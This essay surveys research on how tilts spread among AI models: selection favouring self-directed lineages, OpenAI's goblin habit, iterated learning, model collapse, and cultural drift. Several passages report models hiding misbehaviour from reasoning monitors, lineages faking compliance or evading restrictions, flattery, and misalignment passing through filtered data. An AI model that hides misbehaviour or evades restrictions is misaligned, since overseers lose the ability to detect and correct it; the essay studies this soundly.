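The insurance is worth having only if people can tell which instances helped them. Suppose they restore each aligned instance with probability t and each self-directed one with probability 1 − t. With these numbers, selection favors some alignment only if t is above about 76%. Lo and Zhao derive a minimum accuracy of this kind for their full model. They also find that if AI systems can recover well enough without human help, selection favors no alignment even when people's judgment is perfect.

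Either condition can fail as the two populations change. AI systems may get better at restoring themselves, or become so numerous that each gets too little human help to matter. People may also stop checking, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits of the alignment it encourages. Even if selection favors some alignment, the share it favors can be lower than the share that humans need to survive. These results depend on a stylized model, and Lo and Zhao do not estimate how close real systems are to any of the thresholds.

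Lo and Zhao's results on human control bear most directly on tilts. People could restrict any system they judge to be self-directed. If their judgment is imperfect, a lineage can escape the penalty by behaving well, by merely appearing to, or by evading the restrictions. Selection favors real compliance only when the penalty is large enough to make self-direction a disadvantage but not so large that faking or evasion works better than complying. Lo and Zhao cite a parallel from training, where developers penalized misbehavior that showed in models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior and continued it. When the restrictions end, selection again favors whatever leaves the most copies, and the alignment produced by the restrictions gradually erodes unless people keep rewarding it.

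## Whether a tilt grows when models learn from earlier models

Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so a tilt can also pass from one generation to the next without any competition between variants. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a tilt that may have spread this way. Over several releases, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors.

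OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

A larger rise in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4 led the company to a source. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the prompt for one called Nerdy included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

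The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI also compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures, which nobody had intended.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. This is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Bad advice about cars also spread beyond its original setting in the experiments on emergent misalignment, though the results here were much milder.

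OpenAI then infers a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs mention creatures, and the model starts to mention them more often. Developers then use the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. In support of the later steps, OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

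The search found the words in the data but did not measure how much they contributed. OpenAI does not report training a version of the model without those examples. The reward and its spread to other prompts could explain the rise up to GPT-5.4 even if reusing outputs added nothing.

The evidence from GPT-5.5 is also inconclusive. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex. The habit therefore continued without the personality, but it is unclear whether it would have continued without the reward, because GPT-5.5's training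 may have included the reward, the unfiltered examples or both.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by training two copies of a model without the reward, one with the creature examples and one without. If the copy trained on the examples mentioned goblins about as often as the model that wrote the examples, it would only have inherited the habit. If it mentioned them more often, reusing outputs would be amplifying the habit, making the tilt self-reinforcing.

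### Chains of learners

Cognitive scientists study similar chains under the name *iterated learning*. One person learns a language from another's sentences, then produces sentences from which a third person learns, and so on. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule. A learner of this kind has a *prior*, which gives each possible language h a probability before the learner has heard anything. After hearing data d, the learner updates these probabilities:

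P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h).

Suppose each learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over the generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever language the first learner spoke.

To see why, imagine that languages already occur as often as the prior predicts. The sentences people produce then also occur as often as the prior predicts, and averaging the next learner's choice over all of them returns the prior:

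Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h), summed over all possible data d.

A mixture of languages that matches the prior therefore stays the same from one generation of learners to the next. Any other mixture drifts toward the prior, provided that a chain of learners can get from every language to every other. Giving learners more data makes each copy more faithful, which slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends.

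The result is different if learners always choose the most probable language. The same mathematics applies to models and tilts, so suppose that each model's prior gives a certain tilt a probability of 80%. Models with the tilt show it in 70% of their outputs, and models without it produce similar outputs 30% of the time by chance. Each new model sees just one output from its predecessor. Even when that output shows no sign of the tilt, the updated probability is

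(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

A model that picks at random adopts the tilt 63% of the time in this case, and the chain settles at 80%. A model that picks the most probable option always adopts the tilt, so every later model has it. If each model saw two outputs, it would drop the tilt when neither showed it, and the chain would settle at 85%. Choosing the most probable option can exaggerate a strong prior, especially when models see little data.

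Griffiths and Kalish also work through a chain with only two languages, which needs no assumption about how learners reason. All that matters is how often copying fails in each direction. Suppose a model trained on the outputs of one without a tilt acquires the tilt with probability 0.05, and a model trained on the outputs of one with the tilt loses it with probability 0.01. If xₙ is the share of many such chains that have the tilt after n generations, then

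xₙ₊₁ = 0.99xₙ + 0.05(1 − xₙ) = 0.05 + 0.94xₙ.

The share starts at zero and rises to 5% after one generation, 38% after 10 and 59% after 20. It settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or 83%. Every model has exactly one successor, so there is no selection, and the whole rise belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. This is an example of *transmission bias*, a systematic change introduced by copying.

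The final share depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and their sum determines how quickly the share gets there. If both were ten times smaller, the share would still settle at 83%, but it would be only 5% after 10 generations. The speed matters for AI because a company may release only a few generations of models in several years. The starting point doesn't affect the final share, so if every chain began with the tilt, the share would fall to 83%.

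This calculation counts the models that have a tilt but doesn't measure how strong the tilt is in each. A tilt intensifies only if a copy shows more of it than the original did.

### Language models as learners

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. After learning from a predecessor and before producing data for a successor, each learner does a task that rules out some hypotheses. In practice, this step could be a filter that discards wrong answers or a judge that ranks responses.

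They prove that if all the learners share a prior and always choose the most probable hypothesis, the chain converges on a single hypothesis, which the prior favors over the other nearby hypotheses that the task allows. A slight preference can therefore become fixed unless the task excludes it.

Ren and colleagues first tested this by giving models their predecessors' outputs as input, without changing any model's parameters. Each model had to infer from examples which of five objects could switch on a light, then write new examples for the next copy. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn the screen off after the experiment. This instruction was irrelevant to the puzzle, but confidence that the screen could not switch on the light grew in later copies. The effect was weaker when the first examples gave stronger evidence about the light.

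In another test, a model invented acronyms after reading 20 earlier ones, half of which were common words. After several generations of imitation without filtering, 96% were common words. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the share of common words stayed at 50%. People can therefore keep a tilt from growing by filtering what they pass on, even if the models still lean toward it.

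Ren and colleagues also trained a model's parameters repeatedly with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes a chosen response more probable relative to a rejected one. In each round, another model ranked the current version's responses by helpfulness. The responses became more helpful but also longer, because language models tend to favor long answers. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the responses stayed helpful. Demanding very short answers made them much less helpful.

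A language model's prior is roughly the tendencies it has before it is trained on its predecessor's outputs. Iterated learning therefore favors tendencies that the starting model already has, and a habit added by accident should tend to fade if later models only imitate earlier ones. By this reasoning, a fondness for goblins that came from a reward would need something to sustain it, such as further rewards or a starting model that already had the habit.

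*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to find a model's prior. It cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that overlooking this difference can lead to chains in which models gradually forget the data they were meant to learn.

### Model collapse

When models train on text from earlier models, rare words and constructions gradually disappear and the text becomes less varied. Researchers call this *model collapse*. Part of the cause is chance. If a model uses a phrase in one passage out of 50,000, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 50,000 passages won't contain it, in which case the next model can't learn it from that sample.

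Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether iterated learning explains which parts of a language change in which direction, since chance alone doesn't. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

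The text became more regular. In the LLaMA chain, the share of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%. Uncommon irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" was still mostly intact in the tenth. German and Turkish became more regular too. Nobody had rewarded regular verbs, so this is a good example of transmission bias in language models. The tilt is also fairly broad, since it appeared across many verbs and three languages.

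Guo and colleagues also measured whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. On their scale, human-written English scores about 0.43. The score for the models' text rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the researchers started from artificial text with no irregular forms, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.33. The two runs started from very different text but ended with similar scores, as the theory predicts.

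They then compared three ways of choosing the text for the next generation:

| Text passed to the next generation | Score for structure after ten generations |
|---|---|
| All passages | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.33 |
| The best 70%, as judged by a larger model | 0.48 |

The larger model checked whether a passage could answer questions, was consistent and kept its meaning when summarized. A random filter discards just as much text, so the benefit must come from how the larger model chose passages. However, the language still changed. The score ended above both its starting point and the average for human text, and regular verb forms rose from 62% to 71%. A filter limits changes that affect its criteria, and it may introduce others.

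Guo and colleagues describe the parallel with iterated learning as a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence. They tested only fairly small models and did not vary the tasks that made up the quality score.

### Seven implanted traits

The experiment on verbs followed a tendency the models already had. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) instead implanted seven traits and checked whether they grew. A procedure is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, flattery, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares and general misalignment.

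Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on examples of a trait. They then had it produce new text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the cycle. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each generation's answers for the trait on a scale up to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first fine-tuned model's.

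In one set of experiments, each new model was a fresh copy of the original, fine-tuned on its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. Traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, bliss lasted for 20 cycles without growing. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers began with 24 examples and generated 30 or 40 in each cycle, but when they began with 26, it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. The researchers tried ten times to reproduce one of these increases with different random choices, and every attempt failed. They reproduced a case of growing flattery in five of ten attempts, but in none when they also retrained the first model.

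Free-form documents gave similar results. Across 270 trials with four models and three of the traits, Roe and colleagues found 12 cases of amplification, or about 4%. These cases were somewhat easier to reproduce, but in the examples the paper highlights, amplification occurred with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

Continual preference training, by contrast, increased superstitious optimism and bliss across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Each new model started from its predecessor's parameters, and DPO trained it to prefer its predecessor's responses to the original model's. When the researchers instead restarted each cycle from the original parameters, the growth mostly disappeared. It persisted only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then it stopped after the second cycle.

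Models usually got worse as their tilts grew. One model reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Anyone reading its answers would notice, so a tilt that grows this way is unlikely to last long in a product. Continual preference training did less damage: sentences became very short, but the judge often still rated the responses as coherent. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying case, because a model could become much more biased while still seeming to work.

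The ranking in this experiment was artificial because it always favored the newer model's responses over the original's. If a response differed from the original mainly in showing more of the trait, the training rewarded the trait directly. The result shows what happens when preferences keep favoring a tilt, but not how often real preferences would do so. They plausibly could for flattery, since users may keep preferring agreement. Roe and colleagues also used small datasets, single questions rather than conversations, and only 12 test questions for each trait.

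### What restarts and what ranks the outputs

The experiments differ in what a new model starts from and in what decides which outputs it learns from. A simple calculation shows how these interact. Let s be the strength of a tilt above the starting model's own level. Suppose each new model picks up a fraction k of its predecessor's excess, and something else, such as a ranking, adds g points per generation:

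sₙₑₓₜ = k × s + g.

Suppose each model picks up a share k of its predecessor's excess. If k is 0.8 and nothing adds to the tilt, only 11% of the original excess remains after ten generations. If a ranking adds g = 5 points in each generation, the tilt grows but levels off at g / (1 − k), or 25 points. A model that inherits its predecessor's parameters starts training with the whole excess, so k is 1. The tilt then gains 5 points in every generation and reaches 50 after ten, with no limit except the end of the scale.

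Roe and colleagues found roughly this pattern. When models started as fresh copies and outputs weren't ranked, they mostly kept an implanted trait or lost it. When outputs were ranked, the trait grew little in fresh copies, and in the one exception the growth soon stopped. When parameters carried over and outputs were ranked, the trait kept growing until it was extreme. In Ren and colleagues' study, responses also grew longer when parameters carried over and a judge ranked the outputs.

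Copying can also increase a tilt without any ranking, if the learner already leans that way. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, verbs became more regular in every reported generation, even though each model was a fresh copy and nobody selected the text.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found something similar with gender bias. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on human-written biographies from 28 professions. For five further rounds, they trained it on biographies that the latest model had written. They tested each version on real biographies and measured how much better it recognized some professions when they belonged to men or to women. In one version of the experiment, the model continued from the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography:

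| Round | Gap, fresh start each round | Gap, parameters carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Before synthetic text | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 19.4 |

With fresh starts, most of the increase came in the first round, with no clear trend afterwards, which fits a tilt that levels off. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows more when parameters carry over. That holds in this version, but the result reversed when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The gap ended at 18.9 with fresh starts and 13.5 with inherited parameters. But by then the model with inherited parameters scored about as well as random guessing on a general knowledge test, so its smaller gap may reflect damage to the model rather than less bias.

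These results may differ from those of Roe and colleagues because the tilts had different origins. Gender stereotypes and regular verbs were already in the starting models, whereas the researchers had to implant superstitious optimism. Iterated learning predicts that, when each generation starts fresh, tilts already in the starting model will grow and implanted ones will decay. The difference in origin would also explain why a case of growing flattery was easier to reproduce than one of growing optimism, since language models commonly flatter users anyway. The experiments used different models, data and measures, so this remains a hypothesis. One could test it by implanting several traits at equal strength and checking whether the ones the starting model favors last longer.

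For the goblins, the calculation suggests that removing the reward and filtering the data should be enough if new models start from parameters without the habit. If they start from a model that already has the habit, filtering would stop the data from adding to it but wouldn't remove it from the parameters. OpenAI does not say which parameters GPT-5.5 started from.

### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering also works only if people can recognize a tilt in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this is not always possible. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favorite animal far more often than before.

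Cloud, Le and colleagues published a fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in Nature in April 2026. They report that the share of answers naming owls rose from 12% to over 60%. Numbers from a teacher without a favorite animal had no such effect. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and had it produce numbers. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models.

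The effect also appeared with more ordinary data. A misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers trained students only on correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. About 8% of the students' answers were still misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for students and teachers that start with identical parameters. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in parameters, Δ_T. Its answer to any request, even one for numbers, then changes by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how sensitive the answer is to each parameter. Now train the student to match the teacher's answers by reducing the squared difference between them. Its first step points in the direction

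Δ_S = JᵀJΔ_T, so Δ_S · Δ_T = |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

The student's parameters therefore move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, or at right angles to it, even if the requests have nothing to do with owls. The argument doesn't apply to a student that starts with different parameters, because its J is different.

In the experiments, students trained on a teacher's numbers rarely picked up a preference, such as liking owls, from a teacher built on a different model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because they share their starting parameters. Models that saw the numbers only in a prompt did not acquire the preference, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any model could read.

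The theorem gives only the direction of a single small step, so it doesn't imply that the trait will be noticeable after real training. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they studied were simple and that they don't know exactly how the data transmit them. Some animals also had no effect in the open models they tested.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank determines the size of that addition. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weaker at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

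The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Most of the effect came from the few points in the prompt where the model's name appeared. When the researchers switched off the trained addition at those points, the preference for cats or eagles largely disappeared.

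These results suggest that subliminal learning is a fragile way for a tilt to pass between open models. They don't explain the stronger results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. They are compatible with the theorem, since a student can move slightly toward its teacher without any visible change in behavior.

Subliminal learning is evidence that models can inherit a trait from earlier models, but not that the trait grows. A trait would be growing if students had more of it than their teachers, and their own students had more still. Inheritance alone still matters for how developers should check their data. OpenAI's filter removed creature words, but text without any creatures could in principle still pass the goblin habit to a model with the same starting parameters. Developers could prevent this by replacing all the text that the earlier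 model wrote, not only the passages that mention creatures.

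## Cultural drift as change that nobody steers

Behavior can also spread through a population when no reward or competition favors it. Researchers of human culture often call this *drift*, but the word covers quite different processes. In *neutral drift*, a variant becomes common by luck. In *cultural attraction*, copying mistakes tend to go in the same direction. The economist Robin Hanson uses *cultural drift* to mean that a culture's norms move away from what sustains it because selection and variety are too weak to correct them. More competition would help against some of these processes but not all.

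### Luck in small populations

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, used a model from population genetics to explain why a few first names are very popular while most are rare. In the model, N individuals each have one variant, such as a name, and N new individuals replace them at every step. Each newcomer usually copies a random individual from the previous step, but occasionally invents a new variant. No variant is better than any other.

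Some variants become common anyway. If 10 people out of 100 have a certain name, each newcomer who copies has a 10% chance of copying it, so on average the name's share stays at 10%. The share may rise to 15% by luck, and then it has no tendency to return to 10%, because the next newcomers copy from a population in which 15% have the name. Over many steps, most new variants disappear and a few become very common, but nobody can predict which ones.

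Bentley and colleagues found that real names follow the pattern the model produces. They used a sample of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census, with 4,275 female names and 1,219 male ones. From these two counts, the model predicted that the popularity curves for girls' and boys' names would differ in slope by 0.13. In separate records of baby names, the difference was 0.14. Patent citations and pottery decorations from Neolithic villages in Germany also fit the model.

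A random-copying model's good fit to the final pattern doesn't prove that people copied at random, since other processes can produce similar patterns. Kandler and Shennan (2013) examined how the popularity of pottery decorations changed over time in early Neolithic Central Europe and found that random copying did not adequately describe the changes.

Drift can also be mistaken for selection. A habit that training rewards spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve. *Words as alleles*, which connects the chains of learners in iterated learning to genetic drift, shows that new words can follow such a curve even when no word has an advantage. An S-shaped spread of a tilt among AI systems therefore doesn't by itself show that anything favored the tilt.

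Luck can even spread a variant that people copy less often than its rivals. Suppose one individual out of N has a new variant, and its chance of being the one copied is 1 + s times that of a rival, so that s = −0.05 is a 5% disadvantage. The probability that the variant eventually takes over the whole population is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For N = 5, this is (1 − e^0.1) / (1 − e^0.5), or about 16%. A variant with no disadvantage would have a 20% chance of taking over, so the disadvantage makes little difference. For N = 1,000, the probability is less than one in 10^44.

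| Population size | 5% disadvantage | No difference | 5% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 20% | 24% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 5% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A variant with a disadvantage can take over a population of five through a few lucky steps, but in a large population it would need many in a row.

### Five model families as an illustration

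Now suppose there are five leading families of AI models, and the developer of each new model copies the conversational style of one of the current five at random. One family ends every answer with a question, which makes developers 5% less likely to copy its style. The formula gives this habit a 16% chance of spreading to all five families. If it does, this will take about nine generations of models on average.

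This is only an illustration. The formula assumes that individuals copy whole styles at random, but developers look at test results and complaints, and they can remove a habit on purpose, as OpenAI tried to do with the goblins. The formula is also an approximation for large populations, so 16% is a rough figure for a population of five.

What N should count is also unclear. *Model 9*, part of an online tutorial on modeling cultural evolution, defines N as the *effective* population size, which includes only individuals who could have the trait and so may be smaller than a headcount. If four of five developers train on text from the fifth one's model, the effective number of model families is closer to one than to five. But companies that use these models write many thousands of system prompts, so N could be in the thousands for a habit that comes from a prompt. Even a slight disadvantage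 would then almost certainly stop the habit from taking over.

Under neutral drift, a tilt can spread without having an advantage. If people copy the tilt less often than its alternatives, a larger number of independent families makes a takeover much less likely. Stronger competition also makes a takeover less likely. With five families, increasing the tilt's disadvantage from 5% to 20% lowers the chance of a takeover from 16% to about 8%.

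But the disadvantage in the formula covers only effects on copying. A tilt that harms outsiders may not affect copying at all, and then adding families doesn't change how often tilts eventually take over. Suppose each family has a 10% chance of acquiring a new tilt of this kind in each generation. Five families acquire an average of 0.5 new tilts per generation, each with a 1 in 5 chance of taking over, so they produce 0.1 eventual takeovers per generation. A thousand families acquire 100 new tilts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the rate is again 0.1. A takeover among a thousand families takes about 2,000 generations, though, so people would have far longer to notice the tilt.

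### Mistakes that lean one way

In neutral drift, individuals copy perfectly or invent something unrelated. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in the 1980s that people seldom copy ideas exactly. They reconstruct what they heard from what they remember and already believe, and many people make similar changes. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (Morin, 2016) defends the resulting theory, called cultural attraction. An *attractor* is a form that an idea tends to approach from many starting points. Attraction is therefore a transmission bias toward a particular form.

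Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors in text that language models pass to one another. A model received a text written by a person and rephrased it, continued it or took inspiration from it to write a new one. Another copy of the same model then did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers used six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, and ran each combination five times, making 1,800 chains. At each step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

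They estimated each attractor by fitting a straight line:

value after 50 steps = a + b × starting value.

If b lies between −1 and 1, repeating this calculation converges on a / (1 − b), the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − b. For example, suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.25 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. A gloomy text at −0.8 and a cheerful one at 0.8 would move to 0.1 and 0.5 after 50 steps, and to about 0.33 and 0.43 after another 50. Both are approaching the attractor at 0.4, which has a strength of 0.75.

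Toxicity fell to almost zero very quickly and had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Instructions that left more freedom produced stronger attraction, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B.

The results of a single step often did not predict the results of later ones. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but by the ninth step, Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. A developer who compared the models on single answers could therefore pick the worse one for a chain of agents.

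Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination, but their method detects attractors too easily. A chain that produced random values unrelated to its starting text would have a b of about zero, and so would get the maximum strength without converging on anything. A straight line also can't represent two attractors, yet positivity split into two clusters in both Llama models. The toxicity result is more convincing because the texts gathered in a narrow range.

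These models are also old, and later studies of similar chains have not settled whether newer models have the same attractors. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortions build up when models repeatedly translate a text, and that tighter instructions and less random word choice reduce them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a re-run of a different telephone study, whose instruction to relay messages as accurately as possible may have made the messages artificially stable. The re-run added a plain request to relay the message and a request to be inaccurate, but it used GPT-3.5, which Perez and colleagues had already tested.

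No training took place during the telephone game, so the models' tilts stayed the same size, but their effect on the text grew. A tilt too slight to notice in one answer can become obvious after 50 steps, even if nobody prefers the result and every text has exactly one successor.

### When competition is weaker than the lean

Attraction can also outweigh competition. Suppose shops use AI to rewrite product descriptions copied from other shops' websites. The AI makes 10% of the plain descriptions boastful and never makes a boastful one plain. Customers prefer plain descriptions, so shops copy them 5% more often. If both kinds were equally common, shops would copy 105 plain descriptions for every 100 boastful ones, but only 94.5 of those 105 would stay plain. Plain descriptions gradually disappear even though customers prefer them.

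If shops instead copied plain descriptions 25% more often, plain ones would survive but settle at half of the total. Competition corrects such a tilt only if people prefer the alternative strongly enough to outweigh the errors in copying. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens recommends combining the two processes this way to explain how human practices change.

Adding more shops doesn't help here, though it would in neutral drift. If all the shops use the same model, the same 10% error occurs in each of them, and having more shops only makes the outcome more predictable. Rewriting each description from the manufacturer's original text would help more, because errors can't build up over a single step. Using several models could also help where their attractors differ, as they did for length, but not where all the models lean the same way.

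### Hanson's argument about human culture

Hanson's argument concerns whole cultures. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultural evolution to driving a car. A driver can stay on the road despite bends and bumps, but not if the car goes too fast and the driver's reactions are too slow. By his account, humanity used to stay on the road because cultures varied and the less successful ones died out, but the conditions have changed:

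| Condition | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | One dominant culture among the world's elites |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years |
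| Change within cultures | Peasants resisted new customs | People admire activists who change norms |

Hanson exempts technology and business methods from this, because he sees record innovation there. A company can try a new accounting program by itself and drop it if it fails, but one couple can't change the age at which their whole society expects people to marry. Such norms compete as parts of whole cultures, so selection can do little when there is only one culture.

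He includes predictable change as well as random wandering, so his drift is not neutral drift. He thinks that when selection weakens, people partly return to tendencies that farming cultures had suppressed, such as a taste for leisure and a dislike of authority. This part of the argument resembles cultural attraction.

Hanson's main example is the birth rate. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity is now probably having too few children to replace itself, for the first time. Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and shrink, and innovation to nearly stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling about every 20 years, would then become dominant. A group of 400,000 doubling at this rate for 300 years would number about 13 billion. Hanson expects these groups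 to build a rich, peaceful world culture of their own, which would then begin to drift too.

### What the critics dispute

One objection is that researchers can identify causes for the fall in births, so drift isn't needed to explain it. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the fall to modern life, which makes it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, conclude that parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms about work, parenting, gender and leisure have changed and people have gained more ways to spend their time and money.

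Hanson accepts that there are such causes, and *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* lists nine, including contraception, long education and pensions that replace support from one's children. He calls them misfirings, in which an old habit responds to signals that no longer lead to more descendants. He claims that healthy cultural selection would have corrected these misfirings, and that today's weaker selection does so much more slowly. The two explanations are compatible because both can contribute to the same outcome.

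The claim that correction has slowed still needs evidence. Hanson asked five language models how much faster a healthy process would work. From their middle estimate of about 5.5 times, he concludes that a correction that once took 50 years will now take 275. But the models' estimates are only guesses, and his question assumed that the process had weakened.

*The demographic transition revisited* (2024), a reply to Hanson, attributes low birth rates to selection among ideas rather than to a lack of selection. When people learned mostly from their families, an idea that discouraged having children had few children to spread to. People now learn mostly from strangers, so such an idea can spread widely even if everyone who adopts it remains childless. It may spread faster, because people without children have more time to pass it on. On this view, these ideas are spreading successfully and "drift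 is a sideshow". If this is right, stronger competition among ideas could lower birth rates further, and only competition among groups of people would raise them.

Lewens also argues that cultures can adapt without cultural selection. A government that notices a harmful norm can try to change it without waiting for another country to replace its own. Weak selection therefore leads to trouble only if nothing else corrects mistakes. Hanson doubts that deliberate reform will be enough in this case. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay based on an interview with him, describes resistance to many of the obvious remedies. Governments could encourage insular communities, for instance, but most people strongly dislike cults.

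The same essay calls Hanson's forecast about innovation the weakest part of his case. The forecast relies on economic models, including one by Charles Jones, who writes that his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading theorists of cultural evolution, think universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

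The deepest disagreement is about values. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that if the Amish replace today's dominant culture, cultural selection will have worked as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their culture that would be lost if it were replaced, just as Romans who loved their culture had reason to prevent its fall. In *Our Big Oops* he adds that a lineage must survive to achieve anything in the long run.

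This answer makes survival necessary for what people value, but not sufficient. A culture that lasted by giving up freedom and curiosity would be adaptive in Hanson's sense, but many people would still consider it a loss. Deciding whether a change is bad requires knowing how it affects things people care about, not just whether selection produced it.

### Tilts that every system shares

Hanson's point about variety is the part of his argument most useful for tilts. If only one AI model flatters its users, a company that dislikes flattery can switch to another, but if all the leading models do it, competition has no alternative to favor. The habit of using Google's services in generated code may be a similar case, since it also appeared in models from Google's competitors.

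Such a tilt can persist without giving any model an advantage. It may have entered every model through similar training data and remain because nobody offers a model without it. Price competition among the existing models would not remove it. A new developer with different data might, if customers cared enough about the difference to choose its model. Existing developers could also remove the tilt deliberately once they noticed it.

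### Whether to let AI cultures compete

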